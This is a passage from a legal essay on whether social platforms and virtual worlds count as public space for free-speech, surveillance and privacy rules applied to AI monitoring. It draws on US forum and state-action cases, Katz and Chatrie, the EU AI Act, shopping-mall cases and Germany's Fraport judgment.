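# When does a platform or virtual world become public space for AI surveillance rules?

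## Three legal meanings of "public"

Social networks, online games and virtual reality worlds are private property that millions of people use as places to meet. The companies that run them (operators) record much of what happens there and increasingly rely on AI systems to monitor it. These systems can transcribe speech, flag abuse and estimate personal characteristics from someone's voice or movements. Many of the rules on watching people and controlling what they say depend on whether the place is "public". The word's meaning differs between bodies of law, so a virtual world can be public under one rule and private under another on the same facts.

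A virtual world is a shared online environment where people act through avatars in real time. In a hypothetical one, the busiest spot is a plaza that anyone with a free account can enter. Two hundred avatars are there, and one climbs on a bench and starts talking about a strike at a warehouse. The operator runs software that transcribes every voice in the plaza and scores it against the house rules. A police officer controls another avatar, which wears the default outfit and stands a few metres from the bench.

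Whether the speaker is in public depends on the legal issue. If the operator mutes her, she would want the plaza to be public in the forum sense, like a park, so that whoever controls it has to let her talk. If the police use recognition software to identify people in the crowd, she would want it to be public in the surveillance sense, because some laws restrict that kind of surveillance specifically in public places. But if the officer writes down her words and a prosecutor reads them in court, she would rather the plaza were not public in the exposure sense, because people lose privacy protection for what they do in front of everybody.

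Whether a virtual plaza feels public does not determine whether it is public in law, and each legal meaning of "public" has its own conditions. Koburger emphasises the feeling in *Legal Implications of Public Spaces in Virtual Reality* (2019), noting that people who get hit in virtual reality show the same skin and heart responses as people who get hit in real life. The paper also notes that operators govern these places through licence agreements and terms of service, which let them ban users or delete accounts more or less as they please.

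### Public as open to speakers

In US law, a public forum is government property where the First Amendment limits the state's power to restrict speech. *On the metaphor of social media as a public forum* (González Mama, 2024) describes the categories that American courts use. Streets, sidewalks and parks are traditional forums. Officials may never silence a viewpoint there, and they may restrict a subject only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They may set neutral rules on time, place and manner, such as a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m., if speakers keep other good ways to reach people. The same limits apply when a government deliberately opens other property to speech, such as a municipal theatre, for as long as it keeps that property open. Where officials open a space only to certain groups or topics, or never meant it for public debate, their restrictions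 need only be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints.

Publicly run airport terminals fall into that last and weakest class, even though a terminal may hold more strangers than any park in the city. Forum status depends on government control of the property and what the government has opened it for, not on the size of the crowd.

Our plaza has a crowd but no government owner. The Supreme Court called social media part of "the modern public square" in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), when it struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off such sites. But a state, not an operator, had imposed that restriction, and González Mama finds it unclear whether the justices were invoking the forum doctrine or just using a figure of speech. Three years earlier, in *McCullen v. Coakley*, the Court had noted that people can leave a website if they dislike its message, while on a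 sidewalk they encounter speech they would otherwise tune out.

The Court's ruling on private controllers is less favourable to the speaker on the bench. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private company that ran public access television channels in New York had suspended two producers. Justia's summary of the ruling explains that private bodies have long provided forums for speech, so providing one doesn't turn a company into an arm of the state, and neither does a government licence or heavy regulation. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University that filed a brief in the case, points out that the position changes when government itself provides the forum. If a city council rented a hall inside the virtual world and held its hearings there, the council could owe speakers in that hall free speech duties that the operator doesn't owe them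 in the plaza outside.

### Public as a trigger for limits on surveillance

The EU AI Act uses "public" for a different purpose. With three narrow exceptions, it bans police from using live face recognition and similar tools in "publicly accessible spaces". *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, lists four conditions for the ban. The system must identify people remotely, meaning without their active involvement and by comparison with a database. It must also work in real time, in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. If any condition is missing, the ban does not apply, though other duties in the Act may.

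The reason for the ban is similar to the reason for protecting speech in parks: people who sense that cameras are constantly identifying them may stay away from a demonstration. Classifying a space as public therefore protects the people being watched there, regardless of who owns it. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police putting face recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. The rule treats the mall as public, like a square, even though it is private property.

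However, the definition covers only physical places, so Recital 19 of the Act excludes online spaces. This did not change in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the list of banned practices to address AI-made intimate images and child abuse material. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the police ban unchanged.

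### Public as exposed to others

The leading case on exposure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning in bets from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. Without a warrant, they attached a listening and recording device to the outside of the public phone booth he used. The appeals court found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, because nobody had physically entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agents had carried out a search.

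In Katz v. United States, the lawyers argued at length over whether a phone booth is a "constitutionally protected area". Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, thought this was the wrong question because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". He wrote that the amendment doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, even at home, but may protect what he tries to keep private, even in a place open to the public. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so anyone could see Katz in it. Stewart answered that Katz had gone in to shut out "the uninvited ear", and that he didn't lose his right to do that because people could see him.

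Courts now mostly work from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, which turned this into a test with two parts:

1. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy.
2. Society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

Harlan also thought that Stewart's slogan was incomplete, because the protection people get generally depends on where they are. The booth qualified for protection because a caller who shuts the door and pays the toll has made it "a temporarily private place". Conversations in the open would not qualify, because expecting nobody to overhear them would be unreasonable.

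The woman on the bench fails both parts of the test for what she said, because she was trying to be heard and a police officer in the crowd heard her. If she instead steps aside and confides in the avatar in the default outfit, not knowing who is behind it, she probably still loses. Justice White noted in *Katz* that the ruling left earlier undercover cases alone, so anyone who talks to another person takes the risk that the listener will repeat the conversation, is recording it, or works for the police. Her position improves if she takes two friends into an instance (a separate running copy of the world) that only invited people can enter, and an officer listens in without an invitation, because that looks much more like shutting the door of the phone booth in *Katz*.

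Stewart's point about the eye and the ear matters more in a virtual world than it did in 1967, because people there expose several kinds of information at once to different audiences. The crowd hears a speaker's voice but doesn't see the raw head and eye movements that some headsets send to the operator's servers. On the logic of *Katz*, a speaker who gives up privacy in their voice shouldn't also lose it in the movement data.

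Some justices have opposed the test. Justice Black, the lone dissenter in 1967, objected that the amendment lists persons, houses, papers and effects, and that a conversation is none of these. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Gorsuch wanted to drop *Katz* and return to property rights, while the majority replied that the Court had applied it faithfully for some 60 years. The police in that case had obtained from Google the location records of phones near a robbed credit union. The Court held that this was a search, even though the records were on a company's servers and the officers obtained at most two hours of each user's movements.

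*Chatrie* also narrows what "exposed" means. The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), where the Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in a car's journey on public roads, in plain view of anyone. The majority confined *Knotts* to public roads and to the crude radio beeper the police had used. Phone records also track people inside houses and doctors' offices. The Court had already accepted in *Carpenter* (2018), a case about phone tower records, that people keep a privacy interest in the whole of their movements even though many of them happen in public. So a compiled record can stay private even if each movement in it was visible to somebody.

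### Why the label can help or hurt the same person

The forum sense and the exposure sense of "public" can both work against the same person. If an operator bans a speaker from its virtual plaza, her lawyer might argue that the plaza is today's town square, so the operator must let her back in. If she is later tried for something she said there, the prosecutor might also call it a town square, where nobody can expect privacy. *Halleck* is an obstacle to the first argument, but the second is fairly strong. She could therefore lose her privacy in the plaza without gaining a right to speak there.

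A decent reply to this worry is that a street already combines strong speech rights with weak privacy, and few people find that incoherent, because someone who makes a speech in the street wants an audience. That is true of the woman on the bench, but it is less comforting for the two friends chatting quietly at the edge of the plaza, who don't need a right to address the crowd and could lose a lot if the software picks up every word. Formally, at least, a finding that a place is public in one sense doesn't commit a court to finding it public in the other. Anyone with a coin could use Katz's phone booth, and it was still private while he was in it. González Mama warns that metaphors help people grasp one side of a thing and hide the sides that don't fit, and the "public square" metaphor tends to hide the recording because it draws attention to speech.

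### Who is watching, and what the software does

The operator and the police are watching the same plaza, but they are under very different rules. There is also a third watcher to consider.

- The operator sees everything its servers process, including what no other user can see.
- The state may watch directly, like the officer in the default outfit, or demand the operator's records.
- An outside collector is anyone else who gathers data there for their own ends, for instance a firm that sends in automated accounts to record voices. The best-known real example is Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs on the open web.

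What the AI does also matters. Monitoring means observing and recording, as in the transcript of the plaza. Biometric inference means deducing identity, traits or emotions from features such as face, voice, gaze or movement, as when software estimates from the speaker's voice that she is about fifty and angry. Moderation means flagging or acting on what people do, such as muting her. A single product may do all three within a second, but they raise different legal complaints. Muting her raises a question about speech, while the transcript raises one about exposure. The estimate of her age and mood uses information she may not know her voice revealed, and she may object to it even if she was happy for everyone to hear her words.

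### Why the US Constitution mostly stops at government

The speech and search clauses of the US Constitution restrict the government, while ordinary law mainly governs relations between private parties. Lawyers call this limit on the clauses the "state action" requirement. As the *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019) in the Harvard Law Review explains, the television operator in *Halleck* was a private corporation, so the producers had to show that it counted as a state actor before the First Amendment could help them. A private party can count as one in a few ways. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), for example, the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a company that owned an entire town.

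The Fourth Amendment likewise doesn't cover searches by private parties, even clearly illegal ones, as the Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). *Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons* (Andersen, 1989) concludes that evidence from such searches is therefore admissible. The two-part test thus doesn't protect the speaker from the operator's transcription software, as long as the operator is acting for itself. Stewart wrote in *Katz* that the right to be let alone by other people is largely a matter for the law of the individual states. Her claims against the operator would have to come from those state laws, any federal statutes that apply, or the terms of service she clicked through.

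In Europe she would start from a better position. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, binds companies as well as public bodies, and a company must have a lawful basis before it processes personal data. Police work falls outside the GDPR, but a separate directive covers it and allows biometric identification only where it is strictly necessary. The GDPR also binds outside collectors such as Clearview, which received large fines even though its photographs were already on the open web. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch regulator rejected the argument that other people's interest in fighting crime gave the company a lawful basis, and the Italian regulator found breaches of the rules on fairness and transparency. *Katz* largely removes protection from a face you show to the world, but the GDPR still requires whoever collects the picture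 to justify what they do with it.

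## Private owners and free speech duties in the United States

If the operator mutes the woman on the bench and she sues in an American court under the First Amendment, she must first show that the muting counts as an act of government. Only then does the court apply the public forum rules to decide whether a government could have silenced her there. People who sue platforms usually want to start with the forum argument, because a crowded plaza looks so much like a park, but they tend to lose before a judge reaches it.

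### Forum rules sort government property

The classes of forum described earlier come from *Perry Education Association v. Perry Local Educators' Association* (1983). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Justice White labelled them traditional, designated or limited, and nonpublic. FindLaw's *Government Speech and Government Property Under the First Amendment* gives the example of a limited forum for school board business. The board may keep speakers to that subject, but it needs a compelling reason to ban speech on that subject because of its content.

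Officials face some limits even in a nonpublic forum, the class with the weakest speech protection. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state ban on wearing political badges and insignia inside polling places. Polling places are nonpublic forums, so Minnesota's rule only had to be reasonable. The Court found it unreasonable because election judges had no workable definition of "political" to apply. A city that used a moderation agent to score speech against a vague house rule might well lose for the same reason.

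None of this binds a private owner. Even Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Halleck*, the 2019 case about public access television, accepted that a shop owner may remove a customer, or a host a dinner guest, for airing unwelcome views. The Court had seemed to allow an exception in *Cornelius* (1985) when it referred to access to "private property dedicated to public use", which describes a virtual plaza rather well. But the *Halleck* majority dismissed the phrase in a footnote (reproduced on Justia) as a passing remark in a case about government property.

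So the speaker has to show that the operator itself is a state actor. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion lists the main ways a private company can become one: it performs a function that is traditionally and exclusively the government's, the government compels it to act, or the two act jointly. Another footnote adds that a private body can also qualify when a state delegates one of its constitutional obligations to it, such as medical care for prisoners. Most of the argument about malls, and later about platforms, has been about whether the owner performs a government function, and it began with a case about a town in Alabama.

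### The company that owned a town

Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, belonged entirely to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. It had houses, streets, sewers and a block of shops with a post office, and a traveller on the public highway 30 feet away could wander in without noticing any boundary. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, stood near the post office offering religious literature. The company had posted notices against soliciting without written permission, and it told her she would not get it. When she refused to leave, a deputy sheriff paid by the company arrested her, and the Alabama courts convicted her of trespass.

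In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Black gave two reasons, which have rather different implications. The first was openness. He wrote that "Ownership does not always mean absolute dominion", and that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more the rights of the people using it limit his. The second was function. Chickasaw worked like any other town, and its residents were citizens who needed uncensored information as much as anyone else.

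Court cases in the thirty years after *Marsh* were largely about whether it was decided on the property's openness to the public or on its function as a town. A test based on openness could impose free speech duties on the operator of a virtual plaza with free accounts, while one based on function would require the speaker to show that the virtual world is something like a town, which is much harder.

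Alabama's courts had found that the company never irrevocably dedicated its sidewalk to the public, so it could have closed the whole town. Black accepted that finding and said it did not decide the constitutional question. A clause in the terms of service reserving the right to shut the plaza would therefore not have saved the operator under *Marsh*. Another detail of the case favours operators. The state had arrested, tried and convicted Marsh, so government had plainly acted, even if a company started the process, whereas an operator can mute an avatar without a deputy, a trespass law or a court.

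### The shopping mall cases

The openness reading prevailed at first, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amalgamated Food Employees Union Local 590 v. Logan Valley Plaza, Inc* (1968), usually shortened to *Logan Valley*. In December 1965 a Weis supermarket with non-union staff opened in a new mall near Altoona, Pennsylvania. Between four and 13 union pickets stood by its parcel pickup area with signs about wages. A state court ordered them off the mall's land, which left them on the grass banks by the road, 350 to 500 feet from the shop. The Supreme Court reversed the order. Justice Marshall called the mall "the functional equivalent of the business district of Chickasaw". The public had unrestricted access to it, and he saw no reason why it should matter that somebody else owned the houses nearby.

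The pickets' speech was about a shop in the mall, so Marshall did not decide whether an owner could bar speech on other subjects. Black, who had written *Marsh*, dissented. He objected that *Marsh* was about a whole town, while this mall had no homes, sewage plant or post office.

The question Marshall had reserved soon arose at Lloyd Center in Portland, Oregon, which covered about 50 acres and had some 60 commercial tenants, gardens, an auditorium and a skating rink. On 14 November 1968, five young people walked through its malls handing out invitations to a meeting against the draft and the Vietnam War. They were quiet and left no litter, though one customer complained. Security guards told them to stop or face arrest, and suggested they use the public sidewalks outside.

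In *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for the mall. Justice Powell wrote that a mall does not lose its private character just because its owner invites people in to shop. He read *Marsh* as a case about a company that had taken over all the work of a local government, in a place with no public street where people could have spoken instead. He noted that the leafleters could have used the streets around the mall.

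Lloyd's shopping centre looked less private than the one in Altoona. The city had commissioned Lloyd's 12 guards, who had police authority inside the centre, wore uniforms like those of city officers and could carry handguns. Presidential candidates had spoken in the auditorium because, the manager said, they brought in people who might shop. None of this persuaded the majority that Lloyd had given up its right to exclude speakers, so an operator that invites a senator to hold a rally in its plaza probably keeps that right too.

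The facts of *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976) closely resemble the case of the woman on the bench. Warehouse workers for the Butler Shoe Company went on strike, and four of them carried placards into a suburban Atlanta mall where Butler had a shop. After about half an hour, the mall's manager threatened them a second time with arrest for trespass, and they left. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment had "no part to play" in the dispute.

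Justice Stewart reasoned that if a mall is the equivalent of a town, its owner must follow the same rules as a town, which may not choose between speakers by subject. But *Lloyd* had already allowed an owner to turn away people protesting about Vietnam. If those protesters had no right to be there, neither did strikers, so the reasoning of *Logan Valley* could not survive. Stewart had joined the dissent in *Lloyd*, but he wrote that the Court's duty was to follow the law as it stood, whatever some of its members might wish.

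The strikers did not leave with nothing. Stewart sent the case back to the National Labor Relations Board to weigh their rights under a federal labour statute, which can limit private owners even where the Constitution does not. Many later disputes about private space have the same shape: the constitutional claim fails, and whatever the speaker gets comes from legislation, a contract or state law. (A state may also protect speech in malls under its own constitution, as the Court held in *PruneYard* in 1980.)

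### Traditionally and exclusively governmental

By the time of *Halleck*, the test had become whether the private body performs a function that government has "traditionally and exclusively" performed. A function doesn't qualify just because government once performed it or still does, or because it serves the public. The Court gives running elections and operating a company town as examples of functions that qualify. Those that don't include supplying electricity, running nursing homes, providing special education and representing poor defendants.

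The argument that running Manhattan's public access channels was a traditional government function failed because private cable companies had largely run them in the 1970s and 1980s, before the nonprofit that suspended the two producers took over. The producers then described the function more broadly as operating a public forum. Kavanaugh replied that private businesses also host speech, as when grocery shops put up community bulletin boards and comedy clubs host open mic nights. That answer covers nearly every virtual world, since operators would say that hosting strangers' conversation is what they do.

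The outcome for the speaker depends partly on how she describes the function, which is the weak point of the test. Chickasaw's management was governmental when described as "running a town", but would not have been if described as "letting shops and owning a sidewalk". A 2019 post on the *Notice & Comment* blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that state action doctrine as a whole is arguably "conceptually incoherent". Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, stated her complaint in the title of her essay on the case, *Property Wins Out Over Speech on the Supposedly Free-Speech Court*.

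The law is more settled than the five-to-four vote in *Halleck* suggests, because Justice Sotomayor's dissent depended on facts about New York. The city had secured the channels in return for a cable franchise, state rules opened them to everyone, and the city chose the nonprofit to run them. In her view, the nonprofit had taken the city's place. An operator that built its own world on its own servers, without any such bargain, would probably have won all nine votes.

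### What happened when users sued online

Courts had rejected the company town argument for online services well before *Halleck*. In *Cyber Promotions v. America Online* (1996), a bulk advertiser claimed a First Amendment right to send email to AOL's subscribers after AOL moved to block its messages. The federal court in Philadelphia found that AOL performed no municipal function and that the advertiser had other ways to reach people, including the open web.

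The closest case to our plaza came in 2009, when Sony removed a player named Estavillo from the online network for its PlayStation 3 console. He sued without a lawyer and argued that the network, which contained virtual "homes" and a virtual "mall", was a company town. Judge Whyte dismissed the claim, writing that the virtual spaces "serve solely to enrich the entertainment services" on a private network that people chose to join. *Online Game Network Isn't Company Town* (Goldman, 2009) quotes the passage at length. Whyte also found no other link to government, because no public body had created the network, encouraged Sony to create it or kept the power to appoint its directors.

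Goldman, a law professor who has long followed such disputes, thought this was the first ruling to say directly that a virtual world isn't a company town, and he welcomed it. It is a brief trial court decision against a man who represented himself, and it doesn't bind other courts. The result still looks right under *Lloyd*, but part of the reasoning may not hold up over time. Whyte relied on the network being entertainment. An operator whose world hosts people's jobs, classes and union meetings could not make that argument as easily, though it could still argue that it doesn't run sewers and can't levy taxes.

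In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the conservative media organisation PragerU sued after YouTube made some of its videos unavailable in a restricted mode that schools and parents can switch on, and limited advertising on others. PragerU stressed YouTube's size and openness to everyone. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that hosting speech is not a traditional and exclusive government function, however many people use the host. PragerU also pointed out that an executive had told a congressional committee that YouTube was a neutral public forum. The court held that a company cannot turn its property into a public forum by calling it one. Operators can therefore keep advertising their plaza as a "town square" without much legal risk, at least under the First Amendment.

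Plaintiffs have also mostly failed when arguing that a platform and the government acted together. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, claimed that Meta had worked with federal officials to suppress its posts. The Ninth Circuit found in 2024 that Meta had been applying its own policies, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. The analysis would be different if an official forced an operator to mute someone. The Fourth Amendment has its own test for when a company that searches its users becomes the government's agent.

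### Why the "public square" case did not help

In *Packingham* (2017), the source of the phrase "modern public square," the Supreme Court did not have to consider what a company owes its users. North Carolina had prosecuted Lester Packingham under its social media ban after he posted on Facebook about getting a traffic ticket dismissed. The state action was obvious, so the only question was whether the law reached too far. The justices used the phrase to explain how much a citizen loses when the government bars him from social media.

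Justice Alito agreed with the result but warned against language equating the whole internet with streets and parks. Two years later, the *Halleck* majority stated its general rule for private hosts with no exception for the internet. *Packingham* would matter a great deal to our speaker if a state barred her from virtual worlds, for instance by statute or as a condition of parole, but it gives her no rights against the operator.

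An official can bring the state into a private platform, however. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, had a Facebook page where he posted both family news and information about his work. When a resident, Kevin Lindke, criticised the city's response to the pandemic there, Freed deleted the comments and eventually blocked him. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024) a unanimous Court held that an official's activity on social media counts as state action only if two things are true:

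1. The official had actual authority to speak for the state on the matter.
2. The official purported to use that authority in the posts at issue.

A page that merely looks official fails the first condition. Justice Barrett, writing for the Court, added that when a page mixes personal and official posts, it matters whether the official deletes comments or blocks people. Deleting a comment affects one post, so a court can look at that post. Blocking a person stops them from commenting on every post, so the official risks liability if any of those posts were official.

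This gives a workable rule for virtual worlds. Suppose a mayor rents a booth beside the bench. If her job includes announcing road closures, and she uses the booth to announce them and take questions, she can't eject the speaker for criticising her, but she can if she uses it to talk about her stamp collection. The operator's power to mute people in the booth does not change.

### When the operator claims the right to speak

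The Constitution does not require operators to carry everyone, but a legislature might try to impose that duty. The *Halleck* majority expressly left open how far the First Amendment would allow such a law. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws of roughly this kind, which limited large platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts, and the platforms' trade association, NetChoice, sued.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Kagan's majority opinion still gave strong guidance on feeds such as Facebook's main page. Choosing which posts to show, and in what order, produces an expressive compilation, as editing a newspaper does, and a state can't override those choices to get a mix of opinions it prefers. Operators, who already owed users no free speech duty, now had a free speech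 right of their own against some attempts to impose one.

It is less clear that *Moody* covers our plaza. The platform assembles a feed, but two avatars chatting beside a bench look more like callers on a telephone line. Kagan noted that the record contained little about services such as direct messaging, and the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behaviour. An operator that curates a stage programme has a much better claim under *Moody* than one that drops in on conversations.

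Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. When people at a company decide what counts as unacceptable and an algorithm carries out their decision, she considered the result the company's own choice. She was less sure about an owner who tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a large language model work out what that means. She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case.

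The distinction is awkward to apply to a moderation agent in practice. An operator that bans strike recruitment and has software enforce the ban has made a choice that a court can recognise. If an operator instead asks a model to keep the plaza pleasant, and discovers months later that it treats strike talk as unpleasant, that looks like the case Barrett had doubts about. The operator could still argue that it chose the model, tested it and kept it.

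Courts began to work with these ideas in 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. A federal judge in Florida drew on Barrett's concurrence and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The case concerned a chatbot's words rather than moderation, and the parties have since agreed to settle.

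In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered a California law on personalised feeds for minors. NetChoice asked the court to treat all such feeds as protected expression. The judges thought the answer depended on how a particular feed works and what, if anything, it expresses, so they refused to block that part of the law in full. Operators who want *Moody*'s protection may have to bring evidence about their own systems.

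If courts fully accepted Barrett's doubts and held that the operator's AI tool is not speaking when it mutes the woman on the bench, the operator would lose a defence against legislation, but she would still need a legislature to pass a law that protects her.

### Could *Marsh* come back?

The best argument for reviving *Marsh* online is in Marshall's dissent in *Hudgens*. He thought the important fact about Chickasaw was that one company controlled the places where people could effectively speak to each other. Unlike the majority, he considered it "immaterial that the company also owned a sewer system". A mall owner controls fewer of these places, but it may control every useful place for speech about the mall itself, because shoppers with a complaint about a store need to reach other shoppers there. By the same reasoning, someone with a grievance about how a virtual world pays its creators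 needs to reach the people inside it.

A virtual world also differs from a mall in that speakers have no public place nearby to use instead. The pickets at Altoona had the grass banks, and the Portland leafleters had public sidewalks a short walk away. Powell's account of *Marsh* relied on the absence of any such place in Chickasaw. The operator of a virtual world owns every surface an avatar can stand on, so on this point it looks more like Chickasaw than Lloyd Center did.

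There are several good replies to the comparison with a company town. People lived in Chickasaw, and leaving meant losing a home, while a user who dislikes one virtual plaza can open another app within a minute and complain to a large audience there. On this view, the rest of the internet serves the same purpose as a public sidewalk outside private property. *Halleck* is a further obstacle, since a judge applying it must ask what governments have traditionally and exclusively done, and no government has a tradition of running virtual plazas.

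The practical reply seems to me the most persuasive, because it takes account of the other people in the plaza as well as the speaker on the bench. An operator bound like a city could not remove an avatar for lawful but vile abuse of the people around it, since most insults are protected speech. Kavanaugh warned that private hosts would have to choose between "allowing all comers or closing the platform altogether". Goldman similarly feared that applying constitutional doctrine to disputes between companies and paying customers would seriously harm the online industry. I expect the replies would win in any American court today. They are weaker where a single operator holds an audience that no rival app can reach, and weakest for the woman with a complaint about that operator.

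### Silencing and watching

All of these cases involve people whom an owner removed or silenced, and none of them gives a person a right not to be watched. The manager of Lloyd Center testified that guards watched people in the malls after hours and might follow someone walking through at three in the morning. The opinion includes this testimony as background on how the mall worked, but the dispute was over leaflets.

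A First Amendment challenge to surveillance can fail even when the government does the watching. Four days after *Lloyd*, the Court decided *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). To prepare for riots, the US Army had been gathering information on civilian political activity, partly by sending agents to public meetings. Arlo Tatum and other activists said that the programme discouraged people from exercising their First Amendment rights. The Court held, five to four, that they could not sue, because feeling chilled by the mere existence of surveillance is not an injury a federal court can hear unless there is also a specific present harm or a threat of a specific future one. The activists' case was also weakened by their own lawyer's concession that they were not the sort of people to be cowed.

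If the speaker learns that the avatar in the default outfit belongs to a police officer and feels uneasy about coming back, her First Amendment case probably fails under *Laird* unless she can show a more tangible harm. In *Presbyterian Church v. United States* (1989), the Ninth Circuit let churches sue over immigration agents secretly recording their services because the churches alleged that worshippers had stopped attending as a result. An organiser who could show that half her regulars left the plaza after the officer's identity came out would have a similar argument.

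Winning on *Marsh* would not change much here either. If a court treated the operator as a state actor, the operator could no longer mute her for her views, but it could still transcribe what she says to the crowd, just as the company's deputy could have listened to Grace Marsh on the sidewalk in Chickasaw. She might gain protection for what the crowd cannot perceive, such as her headset's movement data, because an operator bound by the First Amendment for running something like a town would have trouble explaining why the Fourth Amendment did not bind it too.

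## Privately owned public spaces, from malls and airports to virtual worlds

The US Constitution does not require private owners to allow speech on their property unless the property comes close to being a company town, as in *Marsh*. Other kinds of law might help the woman on the bench more. Some owners have accepted public duties in deals with cities, and some courts have imposed duties on owners because people use their property like a street or a square. Both kinds of duty mainly concern access and speech. Privacy regulators have dealt with the cameras in such places, but have paid little attention to who owns the property.

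### A plaza in exchange for floor space

New York City's zoning law limits how much floor space a developer may build on a plot. In 1961 the city rewrote the law to let developers exceed the limit if they left part of the plot open to the public as a plaza. In the densest office districts, each square foot of plaza earned ten square feet of extra floor space, up to a fifth above the normal limit. On a 40,000 square foot plot with a normal limit of 600,000 square feet, a developer who turned a quarter of the ground into a plaza could add 100,000 square feet of offices.

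The owner keeps title to the plaza but must keep it open and maintain it, as must anyone who later buys the building. In *Privately Owned Public Space* (2000), the planning scholar Jerold Kayden counted 503 of these spaces at 320 buildings, in return for which developers had received more than 16 million square feet of floor area. He judged about four in ten to be of marginal use. The city's list has since grown past 550. When the city comptroller audited 333 locations in 2017, more than half lacked amenities the owner had agreed to provide.

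The best-known privately owned public space is Zuccotti Park in Lower Manhattan, which dates from a 1968 special permit that required the owner to keep it open every day of the year. City parks generally close at night, which is partly why the Occupy Wall Street protesters who arrived in September 2011 could stay for two months. The owner, Brookfield, responded with rules against tents and camping. Early on 15 November the police cleared the park. The protesters' lawyers won a temporary order that morning letting them return with their tents, but later that day a second judge, Michael Stallman, refused to extend it.

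In *Waller v. City of New York* (2011), Stallman assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment bound Brookfield. He still held that the protesters had no right to keep tents and generators in the park, because these interfered with Brookfield's duty to maintain it and with other people's access to it. The protesters had not shown that Brookfield's rules were unreasonable limits on the time, place and manner of speech, even though Brookfield wrote them after the occupation began. The permit gave the public a right to enter the park, but *Waller* did not decide whether it also gave them a right to speak there.

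Because these duties come from a bargain, they cover only what the city thought to ask for. In New York that has included seating, planting, lighting and opening hours. A city could also refuse the extra floor space to owners who use face recognition on their plazas, but the 1961 scheme was designed to provide light and open ground.

### Malls in California

In the 1970s, some high school students were collecting signatures in the courtyard of the PruneYard, a shopping centre in Campbell, California, against a United Nations resolution that equated Zionism with racism. A guard told them to leave because the owner allowed no petitions. Federal law did not help them after *Lloyd*, so they relied on California's constitution. In 1979 the state's supreme court held that the constitution protects speech and petitioning in privately owned shopping centres, if people exercise those rights reasonably.

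The owner appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that California had taken his property and forced him to host other people's opinions. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) the Court rejected both arguments. A few petitioners did not damage the value or use of a large mall that was open to everyone, and the owner could still set rules on time, place and manner. Shoppers would not assume that the students spoke for him, since he could put up a sign saying they didn't. The ruling allows states to give speakers this right but doesn't require them to. New Jersey's highest court recognized a similar right at large malls in 1994, but most state courts that have considered the question have refused.

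Later Californian cases would help the woman on the bench if her plaza were in San Diego. In *Fashion Valley Mall v. NLRB* (2007), the state supreme court struck down a mall's rule against urging customers to boycott its shops, so a mall can't ban speech merely because it is bad for a tenant's business. In *Ralphs Grocery v. United Food and Commercial Workers* (2012), the court limited the free-speech right to common areas that the owner has designed and furnished for people to gather, relax or talk. A plaza with benches would probably qualify, though the pavement outside a supermarket door did not.

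### From Frankfurt airport to Facebook

The German Constitutional Court has developed the idea of function furthest. In 2003 an activist and a few companions handed out leaflets against deportations at a check-in desk in Frankfurt airport, and Fraport, the airport's operator, barred her from doing it again without permission. Public bodies held most of Fraport's shares. In its *Fraport* judgment (2011) the Court held that the state can't avoid its duty to respect fundamental rights by acting through a company it controls, so Fraport had to respect them as a city would.

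The Court also held that freedom of assembly covers places open to the general public, including the parts of an airport terminal where people stroll between shops and restaurants, but not the security zone or baggage hall. Fraport could restrict protests to keep the airport safe and running, but not to preserve a pleasant atmosphere for shoppers. American law, by contrast, puts publicly run terminals in the class of forum where speech is least protected.

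*Fraport* was based on public ownership, but the judges added that private companies might have similar duties, or even the same ones, if they take over providing places where the public communicates. The Court acted on that remark in July 2015. An organiser in Passau had planned a 15-minute "beer can flash mob for freedom" on a square that belonged to a private company but was open to the public. About 140 people would open cans of beer on a signal and drink them. The company banned him from the square, and the lower courts upheld the ban. The Constitutional Court let the event go ahead in an interim order, because delay would have defeated its purpose and a short, stationary gathering would burden the owner little. In such an order, the Court weighs the harm to each side without deciding who is right in law.

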